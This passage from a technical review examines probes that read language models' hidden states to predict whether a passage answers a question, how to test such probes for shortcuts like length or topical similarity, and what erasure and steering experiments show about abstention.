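| Lavi and colleagues, direction | Unanswerable | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Template tokens before the reply | Macro F1 | 84, 82 | 69, 73; about 80, 79 with a new threshold |
| Heindrich and colleagues, linear probe | Unanswerable | Gemma 2 | Last prompt token | Accuracy | 85–90% | Good on equations, poor on celebrities |
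| Heindrich and colleagues, best feature | Unanswerable | Gemma 2 | Last prompt token | Accuracy | About 80% | Varies by feature, poor on BoolQ |
| Liu and colleagues, best layer | Correct answer, no context | 6 models, 3–13B | First output token | Accuracy | 67–80%; baseline 54–74% | Not reported |
| *HARISSA* | Correct answer | On-device model | Before the answer | AUROC | 0.63 and 0.81 | Not reported |
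| Blaschuk | Hallucination | 7 models | Before the answer | AUROC | 0.65–0.76 | Not reported |
| Seto, linear probe | Speculative | Qwen3.5-9B | Layers 14–17 | Accuracy | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Seto, layer-change score | Speculative | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Change between layers | AUROC | 0.99 | Not reported |

Lavi and colleagues' results are the best guide to how well an answerability probe built on one dataset will work on another collection of passages and factual questions. A team can realistically expect a macro-average F1 of around 70 if it keeps the old threshold and around 80 if it sets a new one. Individual cases range from about 50 to above 90, so the team has to test the probe on its own documents. Heindrich and colleagues' results provide no dependable figure for other kinds of question.

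The answerability results also cover models only up to 30 billion parameters, and the largest model whose activations Lavi and colleagues read before any output has 12 billion. Researchers have tested probes for correctness on larger open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, but on questions without a context. Outside researchers can test only the prompting baseline on the leading commercial models, and it may be much harder to beat there than it was on Flan-T5.

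## Checking that the probe reads grounding and not a shortcut

A probe can do well on an answerability benchmark by relying on a property that tends to accompany the label, such as the length of the passage, without comparing the question with the context. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a classifier relies on a clue that predicts the label in its training data but not in use. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't expose the shortcut, because the clue predicts the label there too.

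Swapping paragraphs to make unanswerable examples can give the probe several shortcuts. The replacement may cover a different topic, share fewer words with the question, or differ in length from the original. If the two classes come from different datasets, the probe can separate them by style. Hand-written unanswerable questions avoid most of these problems but can introduce another, because their writers may favour certain phrasings, such as negations.

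### How one clue can give 98% accuracy and then fail

Suppose a benchmark pairs 500 questions with the paragraph that answers them and 500 with a random paragraph from another article. A similarity score from 0 to 1 measures how close each question and its paragraph are in topic. The right paragraphs average 0.7 and the random ones 0.3, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A rule that flags every question with a score below 0.5 would be right about 98% of the time without checking whether the paragraph contains the answer.

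A help desk now applies the rule to 1,000 questions, 200 of which its documents don't answer. Its search engine returns only passages that resemble the question, so the scores average 0.7 whether or not the passages contain the answer. The rule correctly flags about 5 of the 200 unanswerable questions and wrongly flags about 18 of the 800 answerable ones. A new threshold fixed several probes on unfamiliar datasets but wouldn't help here, because the rule ranks the help desk's questions at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

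The hidden state at the end of the prompt very likely reflects how well the topics of the question and context match, so a probe could learn the same rule. Such a probe would depend on both the question and the context, so its score would drop sharply if either were missing. To tell it apart from a real answerability probe, a researcher needs passages that match the question's topic but lack the answer.

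### Removing the answer, the question or the context

Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, audited detectors that read a model's activations over a finished answer. They ran each answer through the model first by itself, then with the question, then with the question and the context. A detector of unsupported answers should need the context, but on a stress test where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers, features from the answer alone separated right from wrong nearly as well as features from the full input. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers rather than a simple leak in the pipeline.

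The result was less extreme on PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents. With the full input, one probe scored 0.97 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure on which guessing earns a score equal to the share of positive cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the improvement over guessing. If half of the answers were wrong, for example, the score without any context would be about 0.88. The remaining gap was small but above zero, so the context contributed something.

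A probe that reads the prompt before any output can't exploit the wording of an answer. But the question or the context could still give the label away, so it is still useful to test whether either one predicts the label by itself. If a language model wrote all the unanswerable questions and people wrote the answerable ones, for example, the question alone might be enough.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts correctness. They used a small text-embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers and trained a classifier on these to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier received no input from Llama, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

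One reason is that Llama was much better at some subjects than others. Another is that yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. When Seo and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, the AUROC of their hidden-state probe fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

For answerability from context, a question-only classifier should score close to 0.5, because the question doesn't determine what the passage contains. SelfAware is an exception because, as Seo and colleagues point out, a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is always unanswerable in that dataset, whatever the model knows. The direction that Lavi and colleagues applied to SelfAware may capture something real, but a good score on that dataset can't show that a probe compares a question with a passage.

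Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that a probe needs both parts. Their method, *END*, drops useless passages before a model answers. Their probe reads the last input token and predicts whether a passage is useful for the question. They kept the 30% of passages with the highest scores and counted how many of the useful ones were among them.

| Prompt | NoisyRetrieval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
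|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, then question (as in training) | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Question, then passage | 98% | 83% | 70% |
| Passage only | 25% | 36% | 36% |

Without the question, the probe did about as well as picking 30% of the passages at random. But Jin and colleagues didn't retrain the probe for that test. A new probe trained on passages alone might use clues that the original one didn't, so a full audit should also include that retraining.

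They also trained probes on versions of the models with random weights, keeping only the original token embeddings. If word-level clues were enough, those probes should have worked too. Their F1 was 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for probes on the real models. The gap rules out the simplest clues but not topical similarity, which a trained model can compute and a random one probably can't.

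### Recognising the dataset or the subject

In 2026, an independent researcher tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that was meant to separate true answers from hallucinated ones. It had an AUROC of 0.663 on a mixture of datasets but fell below chance within a single domain, because it had learned which dataset each question came from.

A probe can get that kind of score just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. If a model is wrong on 66% of the questions in one dataset and 34% in another of the same size, a classifier that can only tell the datasets apart predicts the errors with an AUROC of 0.66. The same problem affects answerability benchmarks. In Slobodkin and colleagues' test sets, 69% of the NQ questions and 40% of the MuSiQue questions are unanswerable, so recognising the dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.65 on an equal mixture of the two.

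*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts a control by Hewitt and Liang that measures this kind of clue. Its probes read hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning, and some positions have higher success rates than others. The control shuffles the labels among the states at each position and trains a new probe on them. Each position keeps its success rate, but nothing else about the labels remains predictable. *Selectivity* is the original probe's AUROC minus the control's. The equivalent control for a grounding probe shuffles the labels within each source dataset. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the NQ and MuSiQue mixture and its control has 0.65, its selectivity is 0.20.

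Holding out entire subjects is a tougher test. Seo and colleagues did this with ParaRel, a set of short factual questions tagged by subject, training on some subjects and testing on others. The question-only classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58, close to guessing, and the hidden-state probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Most of the original score was therefore available from the question alone. But the probe's lead over the classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the activations still added information when the subjects were new.

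Examples that share a clue the probe could use as a shortcut should all go in the training set or all in the test set. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe at the last prompt token to predict where a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. It groups related prompts into 135 families and tests on each family after training on the other 134, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a variant of a training problem. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier version of that work built several training rows from each item and split the rows at random. This put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results.

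### Length and difficulty

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* treats length most carefully. Its probe reads the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B and predicts whether the model's code for each of 444 programming tasks will pass the task's tests.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 |
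| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

More flexible models did no better with length alone, so the linear classifier isn't the reason for the low figure. Length therefore explains only a small part of the probe's score. However, the method for removing length from the hidden state was linear, so the hidden state may still reflect length nonlinearly. The tasks also range from easy to hard, and the hard ones may be recognisable from their wording. Without a text classifier for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.842 comes from recognising hard tasks.

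Length could matter much more for grounding. If a researcher makes unanswerable prompts by deleting the sentence with the answer, each is shorter than its answerable version. If the prompts otherwise follow one template, a classifier using only the token count might label nearly all of them correctly.

Kirin directly tested difficulty as a possible shortcut, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic questions. The probe reads the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. It therefore isn't strictly a pre-generation probe, though those tokens don't yet state an answer. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

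Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting question difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. With only 73 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 64% to 84%, which is still above chance. This comparison can't test a probe that reads activations before any output, because two attempts at the same prompt have identical hidden states at that point. The closest equivalent is to keep the question and change the passage.

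### The first-token probabilities

The first-token probabilities come from the same forward pass as the hidden state, so if they predict the label as well as the probe does, the probe is unnecessary.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) gives one way to turn them into a score. Take the K = 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities so that they sum to 1, and compute

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, φ = 1 − H / log K.

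The entropy H measures how spread out the probabilities are. If one token has all the probability, φ is 1, and if all 100 tokens are equally likely, φ is 0. Two equally likely tokens give φ ≈ 0.85, so a high score can mean the model is evenly split between two answers.

Many replies open with a word such as "The", whose probability has little to do with the answer. *The First Token Knows* therefore uses the first token with real content, which may require the model to generate a few tokens first. Seo and colleagues instead told the model to answer in one word, so that the first token belongs to the answer. They used the average of the highest first-token probabilities as the score. On ParaRel, this baseline reached 0.69 against the hidden-state probe's 0.89 when the subjects were familiar, but 0.73 against 0.70 when they were unfamiliar. With a 70-billion-parameter model, its lead on unfamiliar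 subjects was larger, at 0.75 against 0.69.

If the prompt asks for the reply "unanswerable", an even simpler option is to use the probability that the model starts its reply with that word as the score. Lavi and colleagues used this probability to choose their direction.

A probe may also be reading the model's confidence from its hidden states. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this with probes that predict how large a model's error will be when it guesses the next token of a text. For the small GPT-2 model, the Spearman correlation between the probe's score and the error was 0.514, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correlation fell to 0.289 after controlling for the highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector, and to 0.211 after also controlling for the entropy of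 the output. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for grounding probes. Carmichael predicts an error calculated from the probability the model gave to the correct token, so that error is bound to be closely related to confidence. But confidence need not indicate whether a passage contains an answer, since a model can be confident in an invented reply. Parchiev and colleagues measured several uncertainty scores for Qwen3-4B on SQuAD 2.0, and none had an AUROC above 0.59 for answerability.

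The signal left after the controls also varied widely between models of similar size. It was 0.313 for Mistral 7B and 0.255 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the detection limit. A team that changes its model therefore has to repeat the confidence check.

### Classifiers that read only the text

The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so in principle a strong enough text classifier could do anything a probe can. Parchiev and colleagues compared several text classifiers with probes on SQuAD 2.0, giving each only the question and the context. Their best probe pools hidden states from many tokens instead of reading only the last.

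| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.879 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked for a verdict | 0.924 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to give verdicts | 0.957 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked for a verdict | 0.913 | 83.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.913 | 84.6 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.500 | 49.6 |

The probe ranks the questions less well than asking the same model directly. This casts doubt on whether the probe is the best tool for this dataset, but it doesn't suggest a shortcut, since the other methods may be reading the passage well. DeBERTa had already been trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and Parchiev and colleagues take its success as a sign that answerability is a closely related task. ModernBERT's score of exactly 0.5 is slight evidence against an easy clue in SQuAD 2.0, because the model should have learned such a clue during fine-tuning,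 though the training run may have failed.

A better test for shortcuts is to compare the probe with weak classifiers. If a classifier that uses only word counts or topical similarity matches the probe, the benchmark can be solved without finding the answer. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) makes this comparison for finished text. On two sets of news summaries, its linear probe detected unsupported content with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99, about 15 points above measures of word overlap. On ContraTales, where the contradictions are mostly logical, the probe scored 0.75 and word overlap 0.66, a lead of only 9 points. The logical cases may just be harder, but the lower score and smaller lead would also be expected if the probe relied partly on wording in the news summaries.

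### A checklist

The results below are for a balanced test set. "Retrain" means fitting a new probe on the reduced input.

| Test | Result if the probe reads grounding | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question only: remove the context and retrain | AUROC near 0.5 | The phrasing or subject predicts the label |
| Context only: remove the question and retrain | AUROC near 0.5 | The passages differ in length, style or source |
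| Prompt length alone | AUROC near 0.5, and removing length barely changes the probe's score | The token count comes close to the probe |
| Text-embedding similarity between question and context | Well below the probe, which still works among prompts of equal similarity | The probe fails once similarity is equal |
| Text classifier on the same input | Word counts score near 0.5; a strong classifier may match or beat the probe | Word counts come close to the probe |
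| Shuffled labels | AUROC near 0.5 | Test data has leaked into training |
| Matched pairs that differ in one decisive sentence | The unanswerable version scores higher in most pairs | About half of the pairs are in the right order |
| Whole sources held out | A modest drop in AUROC, with every source well above 0.5 | A score near 0.5 on new sources |
| First-token probabilities | Adding the probe's score improves predictions on new questions | The probe adds nothing |

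Shuffling the labels should be the easiest test to pass. Carmichael did this ten times on GPT-2 and got an average correlation of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. But shuffling the labels separately for each question doesn't detect passages that appear in both the training and test data. Giving all the questions about a passage the same random label fixes this, because a probe can then score above 0.5 only by recognising passages from training.

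Matched pairs take the most work and provide the most information. One sentence in the passage changes, and everything else stays the same. The new sentence should be about as long as the old one and contain the same type of detail, so that the presence of a date, for example, isn't a clue. A second question that only the new sentence answers makes the test stricter:

| Sentence in the passage | "When did the bridge open?" | "When was the bridge photographed?" |
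|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| "The bridge was photographed in 1932." | Unanswerable | Answerable |

Each question and each passage appears once in each class, so neither can predict the label on its own. A probe that adds a score for the question to a score for the passage, f(question) + g(passage), can't separate the classes either. With questions 1 and 2 and passages A and B, the scores of the two answerable prompts total f₁ + gA + f₂ + gB, and those of the two unanswerable prompts total f₁ + gB + f₂ + gA, which is the same. To separate the classes, the score has to depend on how the question and the passage relate to each other.

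The probe can still succeed by using word overlap, because "open" is closer to "opened" than to "photographed". Some questions should avoid the passage's words, for example by asking when traffic first crossed the bridge. With 200 pairs, random guessing would order between 43% and 57% of them correctly 95% of the time, so even a moderate signal would be detectable.

### A real signal can exist alongside a shortcut

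If a benchmark contains a shortcut, a probe could have reached its score without reading grounding. The probe may still have used a grounding signal together with the shortcut. Even if it used only the shortcut, the hidden states may contain a grounding signal that a probe trained on data without the shortcut could find.

The NoisyRetrieval dataset that Jin and colleagues built comes close to the matched-pair test. Each question is about an item with five attributes, such as its colour, material and brand. One passage describes the right item and twelve describe others. In the hardest version, the other items share four of the five attributes, so topical similarity is little use for finding the right passage. Llama 3 8B answered only about 7% of those questions correctly, yet the probe placed the right passage in its top 30% in 99% of cases. That is about four of the thirteen passages, so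 the result doesn't show that the probe ranked the right one first, but a random choice of four would include it less than a third of the time.

Transfer between datasets built in different ways is also evidence against a pure shortcut. In SQuAD 2.0, the same paragraph can serve both answerable and unanswerable questions, so its length or style can't reveal the label. In NQ, the length or style of the swapped paragraphs could reveal it, but nobody wrote the questions to be unanswerable. The direction Lavi and colleagues found on SQuAD also works on NQ, which a quirk of either dataset can't easily explain. In a more extreme case, a probe that Heindrich and colleagues trained on SQuAD paragraphs also did well on equations with a missing value.

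This argument is weaker when the datasets were built in the same way. NQ and MuSiQue both rely on swapped paragraphs, so a probe for topical similarity could transfer between them. Poor transfer doesn't prove that a probe uses a shortcut, either. Heindrich and colleagues' SQuAD probe, which failed on yes-or-no questions, may just have learned a narrower kind of answerability. Matched pairs written in the style of the new dataset would help separate these explanations.

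## Whether the signal predicts and governs what the model writes

Even a probe that detects answerability without relying on shortcuts can mispredict the reply, because the model may abstain when the answer is missing or ignore an answer that the passage contains. How often the probe's flag and the reply disagree depends on how readily the model abstains. With a plain prompt, Flan-UL2 declined about 33% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, as calculated from scores published by Slobodkin and colleagues. A perfect answerability probe would flag every one of 200 such questions, but the model would still answer about 133 of them. When the prompt hinted that it could decline, the model's F1 was 92.3. If its precision and recall were about equal, it would answer only about 15 of the 200. The probe would be equally accurate about the passages in both cases. A team that wants to predict speculative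 replies therefore has to label its examples by what the model writes under the prompt the team will use.

The hidden states seem to hold some information about whether the model will answer or decline. Slobodkin and colleagues plotted the final-layer states in three dimensions and marked the unanswerable questions that the models had answered anyway. These lay between the answerable questions and the ones that the models had declined, as if the signal that the answer was missing were weaker. But the plot doesn't measure how well a question's position predicts the reply.

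### Two studies without a passage

A 2026 forum post seems to show a much wider gap between what a model encodes and what it does. The post describes a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations at the last prompt token, using the SelfAware questions. At layer 15, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 97.4%. But the model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The post concludes that the model represents answerability but often doesn't act on it.

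The full counts suggest a different reading:

| SelfAware label | Model answered | Model abstained | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions, so its abstentions must have depended on something other than SelfAware's labels. Many of the answerable questions are trivia that a model of this size may not know, and Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The post counts all 780 answers to unanswerable questions as hallucinations, which is too harsh because many of those questions are matters of opinion, and a reply that discusses several views isn't made up.

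The post also reports that the probe scored the unanswerable questions the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than those the model declined. If the scores are roughly normal, the answered question would score as more unanswerable in about 59% of pairs made up of one answered and one declined question. This is the reverse of the pattern in Slobodkin and colleagues' plots, and it makes sense if the model tends to discuss the most obvious opinion questions rather than decline them.

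A second probe, trained to predict correct abstention, had a balanced accuracy of at most 74.1%. This doesn't show that the hidden states encode abstention poorly. If the comparison was between correct abstentions and all other cases, flagging every unanswerable question would score 87.5%, so the probe's threshold must have been badly placed. Otherwise, the comparison must have covered only unanswerable questions.

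None of these prompts included a passage, so the experiment can't show whether a model answers despite an internal signal that the context lacks the answer. Kazei's experiments have the same limitation, since they used 784 factual questions with no source material. But Kazei labelled the model's replies, so his probe predicts behaviour directly. Before Qwen3-1.7B produced its first output token, the probe separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

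Kazei also compared the probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording, length and subject. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above the best of them for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points above for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the lead was only 2.2 points, which could be noise, but it was 18 to 25 points on two other question sets. The hidden state therefore carries information about a coming refusal beyond what is in the question alone. The refusals may have a narrow trigger, since all 147 of Qwen's were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year.

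### Probes for memory versus context

When the passage does contain the answer, a grounding probe has to predict whether the model will use it. Training such a probe requires replies known to come either from the passage or from the model's memory. Passages that contradict the model's memory, such as the 1938 passage, make it possible to tell which source a reply came from. But a probe trained on them may learn to recognise the contradiction rather than predict which source the model will use.

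Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid conflicts by leaving the model only one source at a time. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, works as follows:

1. It takes a Wikipedia passage and picks up to three names from it.
2. It tests whether the model can produce each name without the full passage, using a dialogue, a direct question and a text to continue. One success is enough to count the name as known.
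3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini deletes a different one. The model then has to read the name from the passage.
5. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The king is called", for the model to complete.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of all layers, with learned weights. Its macro-average F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly predicts the label.

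The probe was right about 92% to nearly 100% of the time on SQuAD questions the models couldn't answer without the paragraph, and on WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs. Labelling every answer "context" when a paragraph is present would also get both sets right, so Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs. The probe attributed 92% of those answers to memory. When the model knew the answer and the right paragraph was also present, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to context, so it isn't just detecting facts the model has memorised.

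However, all of these results fit a simpler rule, which is to label an answer "context" if it appears somewhere in the prompt. The first generated token is almost always the first piece of the name, so the probe reads the activations after the model has begun to write the answer. A short program that searches the passage for the model's answer could label most of AttriWiki without using the activations.

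Only one of the tests separates that rule from a real source signal. Brink and colleagues put the right answer into an unrelated text, where it appears word for word but doesn't answer the question. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a small neural network's fell to 54%. The linear probe therefore seems to use more than the repeated word, but the word still causes errors fairly often. The neural network had been slightly more accurate on AttriWiki itself, which illustrates how a more flexible probe can pick up a shortcut.

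Brink and colleagues also compared their AttriWiki probe with an earlier one by Tighidet and colleagues, which reads the last input token, before the model writes anything. On prompts with a false statement that contradicted what the model had memorised, the earlier probe had a macro-average F1 of 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the AttriWiki probe. The probes differ in their training data and in how they use the layers, so it isn't clear how much the later reading position helps.

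Models make more mistakes when they use the wrong source. When the model knew the fact and the paragraph was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the paragraph were wrong up to 70% more often than those it attributed to memory. If 30% of the answers from memory were wrong, the error rate for answers from the paragraph could be as high as 51%. When the model needed the paragraph, errors were about 30% more common if it answered from memory. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

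Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found internal features for whether an answer comes from the context or from memory. Their examples show that an answer can come from the context without being grounded in it. In one, they asked Llama 3.1 8B which company used Saint Helena as an important port. The passage didn't say, but it mentioned a Royal Mail Ship that sailed there. The answer "Royal Mail Ship" comes from the context, but the passage doesn't support it. The right answer, the East India Company, would come from memory. A probe could correctly label the source of both answers and still give false confidence in the one copied from the passage.

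Xin and colleagues read sparse-autoencoder features at the last input token. For each feature, they calculated

s = r(target) − r(baseline),

where r is the share of replies of a given kind for which the feature was active. A feature that is active before 70% of context-based replies and 20% of memory-based ones has a score of 0.5. They did the same for refusals and answers. Features with high scores in either direction were most common in the middle layers. These scores show that the last prompt token contains information about the coming behaviour, but Xin and colleagues used them to choose features for steering and didn't build a detector from them.

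In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a related but different question, whether the model saw a passage in training. They run the model with and without the passage, subtract one hidden state from the other, and measure the difference along one direction at each of several layers. Their main test counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen in training and passages from after 1 February 2018 as unseen. The method distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 in nine models, while the best measures based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

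Because the two groups come from different years, anything that dates a text could help to separate them. The models' training data also run well past 2018, so the models may have seen some of the "unseen" passages. Even if a model saw a passage in training, it may not be recalling it when it answers. If it saw the bridge passage and answers "1932", it could still have read the date from the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't establish the source of an individual answer. They also disrupted blocks of layers with random noise, which lowered the detector's AUROC. This shows which layers the detector depends on, but not which layers determine where the model gets its answer.

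The methods differ in whether they could warn a user before the model writes anything:

| Method | What it tells apart | What it reads | Available before output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighidet and colleagues | Context or memory, in conflicts | Last input token | Yes |
| Xin and colleagues | Context or memory; refusal or answer | Last input token | Yes, but not tested as a detector |
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Last prompt token | Yes |
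| Brink and colleagues | Context or memory | First generated token or end of the name | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Passage counted as seen in training or not | Hidden states and outputs, with and without the passage | Not as published |

Detectors of unsupported answers need even more of the reply. For example, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features from the tokens of the finished answer. The strongest results on identifying an answer's source therefore come from methods that use at least part of the answer, and the one score in the comparison obtained before any output is modest.

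### Erasing the answerability signal

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change the hidden states and look for a change in the reply.

Slobodkin and colleagues tried to remove answerability from the final layer of Flan-UL2. They used a method by Belrose and colleagues that makes the average hidden state the same for both classes while changing the states as little as possible. For two classes of equal size, it amounts to

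h′ = h − v · [w · (h − m)] / (w · v).

v is the difference between the class averages, m is the average of all the hidden states, and w is v adjusted for how much the states vary in each direction. If the numbers in the hidden state vary equally and independently within each class, w can equal v.

In the earlier two-number example, answerable questions averaged (1, 0) and unanswerable ones (2, 2), so v = (1, 2) and m = (1.5, 1). The new question at (1.8, 1.5) moves by −0.26 × v to (1.54, 0.98). Its score along v drops from 2.15 to 1.57, the midpoint between the two classes. Every other question's score moves to the same midpoint. After this step, logistic regression can't do better than giving every question the same probability.

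Slobodkin and colleagues applied the erasure at the first generation step, with the plain prompt. The model generated three candidate replies and returned the most probable. They also tried a relaxed rule, which counts the model as declining if any of the three candidates declines.

| Measure on SQuAD 2.0 | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for declining, most probable reply | 50.1 | 31.2 |
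| F1 for declining, any of the three replies | 65.4 | 32.7 |
| Exact matches on answerable questions | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The first row corresponds to a fall in abstention on unanswerable questions from about 33% to about 18%. Before erasure, even when the model invented an answer, its lower-ranked candidate answers often included a refusal. Erasure removed most of these refusals too. This is good evidence that the answerability information in the final hidden state affects whether the model declines to answer.

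The erasure result is weaker evidence about how the model reaches that point. Later tokens don't attend to the output of the final layer, so the erasure could affect the reply only by changing the first token. The erased direction may have encoded a comparison of the question with the passage, or just a preference for the first token of a refusal. The model also got worse at answering answerable questions, which suggests that the erasure did some general damage. Erasing an unrelated direction that changes the hidden states by the same amount would show how much of the drop came from such damage.

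### Steering towards and away from abstention

Lavi and colleagues varied the signal's strength rather than removing it. They added α times their direction to the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, with α between −2 and 2. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each reply was an abstention. The results below are averages over their datasets.

| Strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
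|---|---|---|
| α = +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly influences abstention. At +2 the model declines almost every question, including those whose answer is in the passage. A large effect at +2 was expected, because Lavi and colleagues picked the direction for making the models start to say "unanswerable" when it was added, and they measured the effect on the same development questions they had used to pick it. The result at −2 is more informative because they hadn't selected the direction for its effect when subtracted.

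Neither result shows what the direction represents. It could encode that the passage lacks the answer, so adding it should make the model treat every passage as insufficient and decline. It could also encode a readiness to abstain, so adding it would make the model decline without changing how it reads the passage. Both explanations predict high abstention at +2 and low abstention at −2, so the 95.2% on answerable questions doesn't count against either.

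The direction might also just promote the word "unanswerable". Xin and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on their own features. Their prompt told the model to reply "Unknown" if the passage had no relevant information. They found features that induced this reply in more than 90% of cases, then changed the required word to "NULL". The success rate of later features fell to about zero, while features from layer 19 and earlier generally did better. The later features had promoted the word "unknown", while the earlier ones were closer to a decision to decline.

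Lavi and colleagues' direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes from layer 16 of 32, within the range where Xin and colleagues' features tended to survive the change in a closely related model. The direction is therefore less likely to only promote a word, although their selection method favored directions that promote one. Repeating Lavi and colleagues' steering test with "NULL" in place of "unanswerable" would be an easy way to settle this.

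When Xin and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature, attention heads that copy text from the prompt attended less to the passage and more to the word "Unknown" in the instructions. Strengthening random features had no such effect. So in this set-up, the model declines at least partly by copying the refusal word instead of something from the passage. A model might not decline in the same way if the prompt gave it no word to copy.

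In Kazei's steering experiments, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state towards refusal made every reply start like a refusal, often with "As", but only about a third went on to refuse. The rest returned to answering the question. Forcing the opening words without touching the hidden state produced refusals at the same rate, so the push seems to have done little beyond changing the opening. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of the refusals it began after a very strong push, and 30% to 40% after weaker ones.

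The opposite push turned most of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and left already correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and not the knowledge behind it. His questions had no passage, so this doesn't carry over directly to answerability from context, but it does show that a direction can predict and cause refusals without containing a judgement about whether the model has the answer. In Lavi and colleagues' experiment, the opening is practically the whole reply, because the prompt asks for the single word "unanswerable". Their abstention rates therefore can't show whether the direction controls only the opening or also the knowledge behind it.

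### Separating a missing answer from a readiness to abstain

Some evidence supports the view that models encode the absence of the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes worked about as well with the plain prompt, even on datasets where the models rarely declined to answer under that prompt. Lavi and colleagues' direction also identifies more unanswerable questions than the model declines to answer, so its score must reflect more than the model's final choice.

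However, both findings could be explained by a tendency to abstain that varies in strength. When the model answers, that tendency might be too weak to make it decline but still strong enough for a probe with a lower threshold to detect. Flan-UL2's runner-up replies included refusals, as this explanation would predict. Lavi and colleagues' prompt also tells the model to check first whether the passage can answer the question, so a direction found with that prompt might not exist in the same form without the instruction.

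The way to separate the two is to make them point in opposite directions. In the usual prompt, the model should abstain when the answer is missing. A reversed prompt could tell it to reply "withheld" if the passage gives the answer, and otherwise to answer from memory. For the question of when the bridge opened, the explanations then predict the following scores on a direction found with the usual prompt:

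| Instruction | Passage | Reply that follows the instruction | Score if it tracks a missing answer | Score if it tracks readiness to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Gives the date | "1932" | Low | Low |
| Usual | Lacks the date | "unanswerable" | High | High |
| Reversed | Gives the date | "withheld" | Low | High |
| Reversed | Lacks the date | "1932", from memory | High | Low |

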